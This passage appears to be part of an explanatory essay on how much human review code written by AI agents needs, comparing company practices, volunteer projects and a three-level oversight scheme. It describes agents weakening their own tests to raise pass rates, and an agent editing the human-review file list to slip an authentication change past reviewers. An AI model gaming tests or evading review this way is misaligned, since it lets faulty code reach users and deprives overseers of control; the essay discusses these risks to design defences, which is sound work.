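Cheating is especially harmful when the agent also writes the tests, because it can let more faulty changes through while raising the pass rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes 100 changes and 20 are faulty. Independent tests catch 15 of the 20, so 85 changes pass and 5 of those (6%) are faulty. If the agent writes the tests and weakens them so that 10 of those 15 faulty changes pass, 95 changes pass in total and 15 of them (16%) are faulty.

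Projects can reduce this risk by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, as StrongDM often does with its scenarios. They can also have a person review any change to existing tests. Meta keeps automated sources with "test" in their name out of automatic merging so that the test infrastructure doesn't change without human oversight. Yet RADAR's list of safe changes includes adding tests, and a new test that checks nothing may look as safe as a good one.

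A second AI reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. All the reviewers in the Claude Code team's process are Claude. paddo, who adds a review by another company's model, found 51 cases where such a model had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, it found a serious bug. These are rough figures from one developer. They cover only about ten changes with serious bugs, one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs were introduced after Claude's review. The figures suggest that a second model is worth the small cost, but not that two models can replace a person who knows what the code should do.

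### Why companies and volunteer projects can reasonably differ

A company that runs its own service can often undo a bad change in minutes. A bad change to a compiler or library is harder to undo, because other people build the software into their own products and some won't update for years. Reverting a faulty optimisation in LLVM's repository doesn't fix the programs that people have already compiled with it. Volunteer projects also have less monitoring. A company can see errors rise on its own servers, while a project may learn of a fault only when a user reports it.

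Companies also know their staff. For a human-written change to qualify for RADAR, its author must have a suitable role and belong to a team with an on-call rotation, so somebody will be available if the change fails. Engineering interns also need at least 60 days of employment. *Agentic process evidence* points out that review controls assumed an author who stays available for questions, whereas an agent's session ends and leaves nobody to ask. At a company, the employee who ran the agent can answer instead, but an open source contributor may never reply again.

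Liability can favour either more human review or less. A company has good reason to be careful because it answers to its customers and sometimes to regulators, but it also earns money from faster releases and can decide how much risk to accept. Open source licences usually disclaim liability, yet volunteers still have to repair the damage and gain little from moving faster. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that software built without human review inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. StrongDM's customers might reasonably want to know who is responsible for a fault in code that nobody was allowed to read.

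The throughput argument is also much weaker for volunteers. If an engineer at Meta saves a day by using an agent and a colleague spends two hours reviewing the result, the company gains, but a volunteer maintainer who reviews a stranger's code loses two hours while the stranger gains the day. A project with a long queue of pull requests has little reason to accept more risk to get more of them. Even Meta keeps open source code out of RADAR.

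Volunteer projects don't have to treat every change alike. LLVM's Bazel bot is a good example of a narrow exception, because its fixes are small, a build tests them and a reviewer wants the work. Being a company doesn't justify skipping review everywhere, because some companies also write code that they can't easily recall after release.

### One risk scheme applied to three changes

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting agents' actions into three levels by their impact and how easily people can reverse them. For code, the levels could work like this:

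- **Autonomous:** the change merges once it passes automated checks.
- **Notify:** the change merges, and a person reads it soon afterwards.
- **Approve:** a person reads the change before it merges.

It also helps to ask whether anyone would notice a fault, since people can't reverse what they haven't noticed.

| Change | Harm if it is wrong | Can people undo it? | Would they notice? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
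| A typo on a help page | Slight confusion | Yes, in a minute | Probably | Autonomous |
| A rule for free delivery | Customers pay the wrong amount | Yes, with refunds | Perhaps, after complaints | Approve, with one reader |
| A token check in an authentication library | Strangers get into accounts | Not once data has leaked | Perhaps not | Approve, with two readers |

The typo fix can merge without human review if the automated check confirms that only ordinary prose changed. The check shouldn't rely on the description "fix typo", because a one-letter edit to an installation command could direct users to a malicious package. A person should review changes to commands, links and any text that a program reads. Skipping review saves a small project very little time, since anyone can read one corrected word in seconds, but the check may be worth setting up for a company with thousands of such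 changes.

For the payment rule, suppose orders of £50 or more should get free delivery, but the agent writes `total > 50`. Its tests use orders of £49 and £51, and both pass. A reader who knows the rule can see that an order of exactly £50 will be charged for delivery. That reader should also run last month's orders through the old and new versions and check every price that changed. The comparison shows which customers the change affects, but someone who knows the rule still has to judge whether they are the right ones. The Claude Code team would require a person to review the change because it concerns billing. RADAR would probably require one too, because its AI reviewer has to confirm that no business logic needing human judgment has changed.

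The authentication library needs the most reading. Suppose the agent simplifies the function that checks login tokens and accidentally makes it accept expired ones. Everyone with a valid token can still log in, so the usual tests pass and a staged release looks normal. Two people should read the full change, including its tests and dependencies. One of them should also write tests with expired, altered and forged tokens, without starting from the agent's tests. A proof that the function never accepts an expired token would rule out this fault more reliably than either reader could, but it wouldn't rule out a new line that writes every token to a log file.

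Contributors have a reason to put their changes in the lowest risk level, and an agent trying to finish its task might too. The project should set the levels by rules contributors can't control, such as a list of files that always need human review. The file containing that list must also be on it, or an agent could remove the authentication library from the list in one pull request and change the token check in the next.
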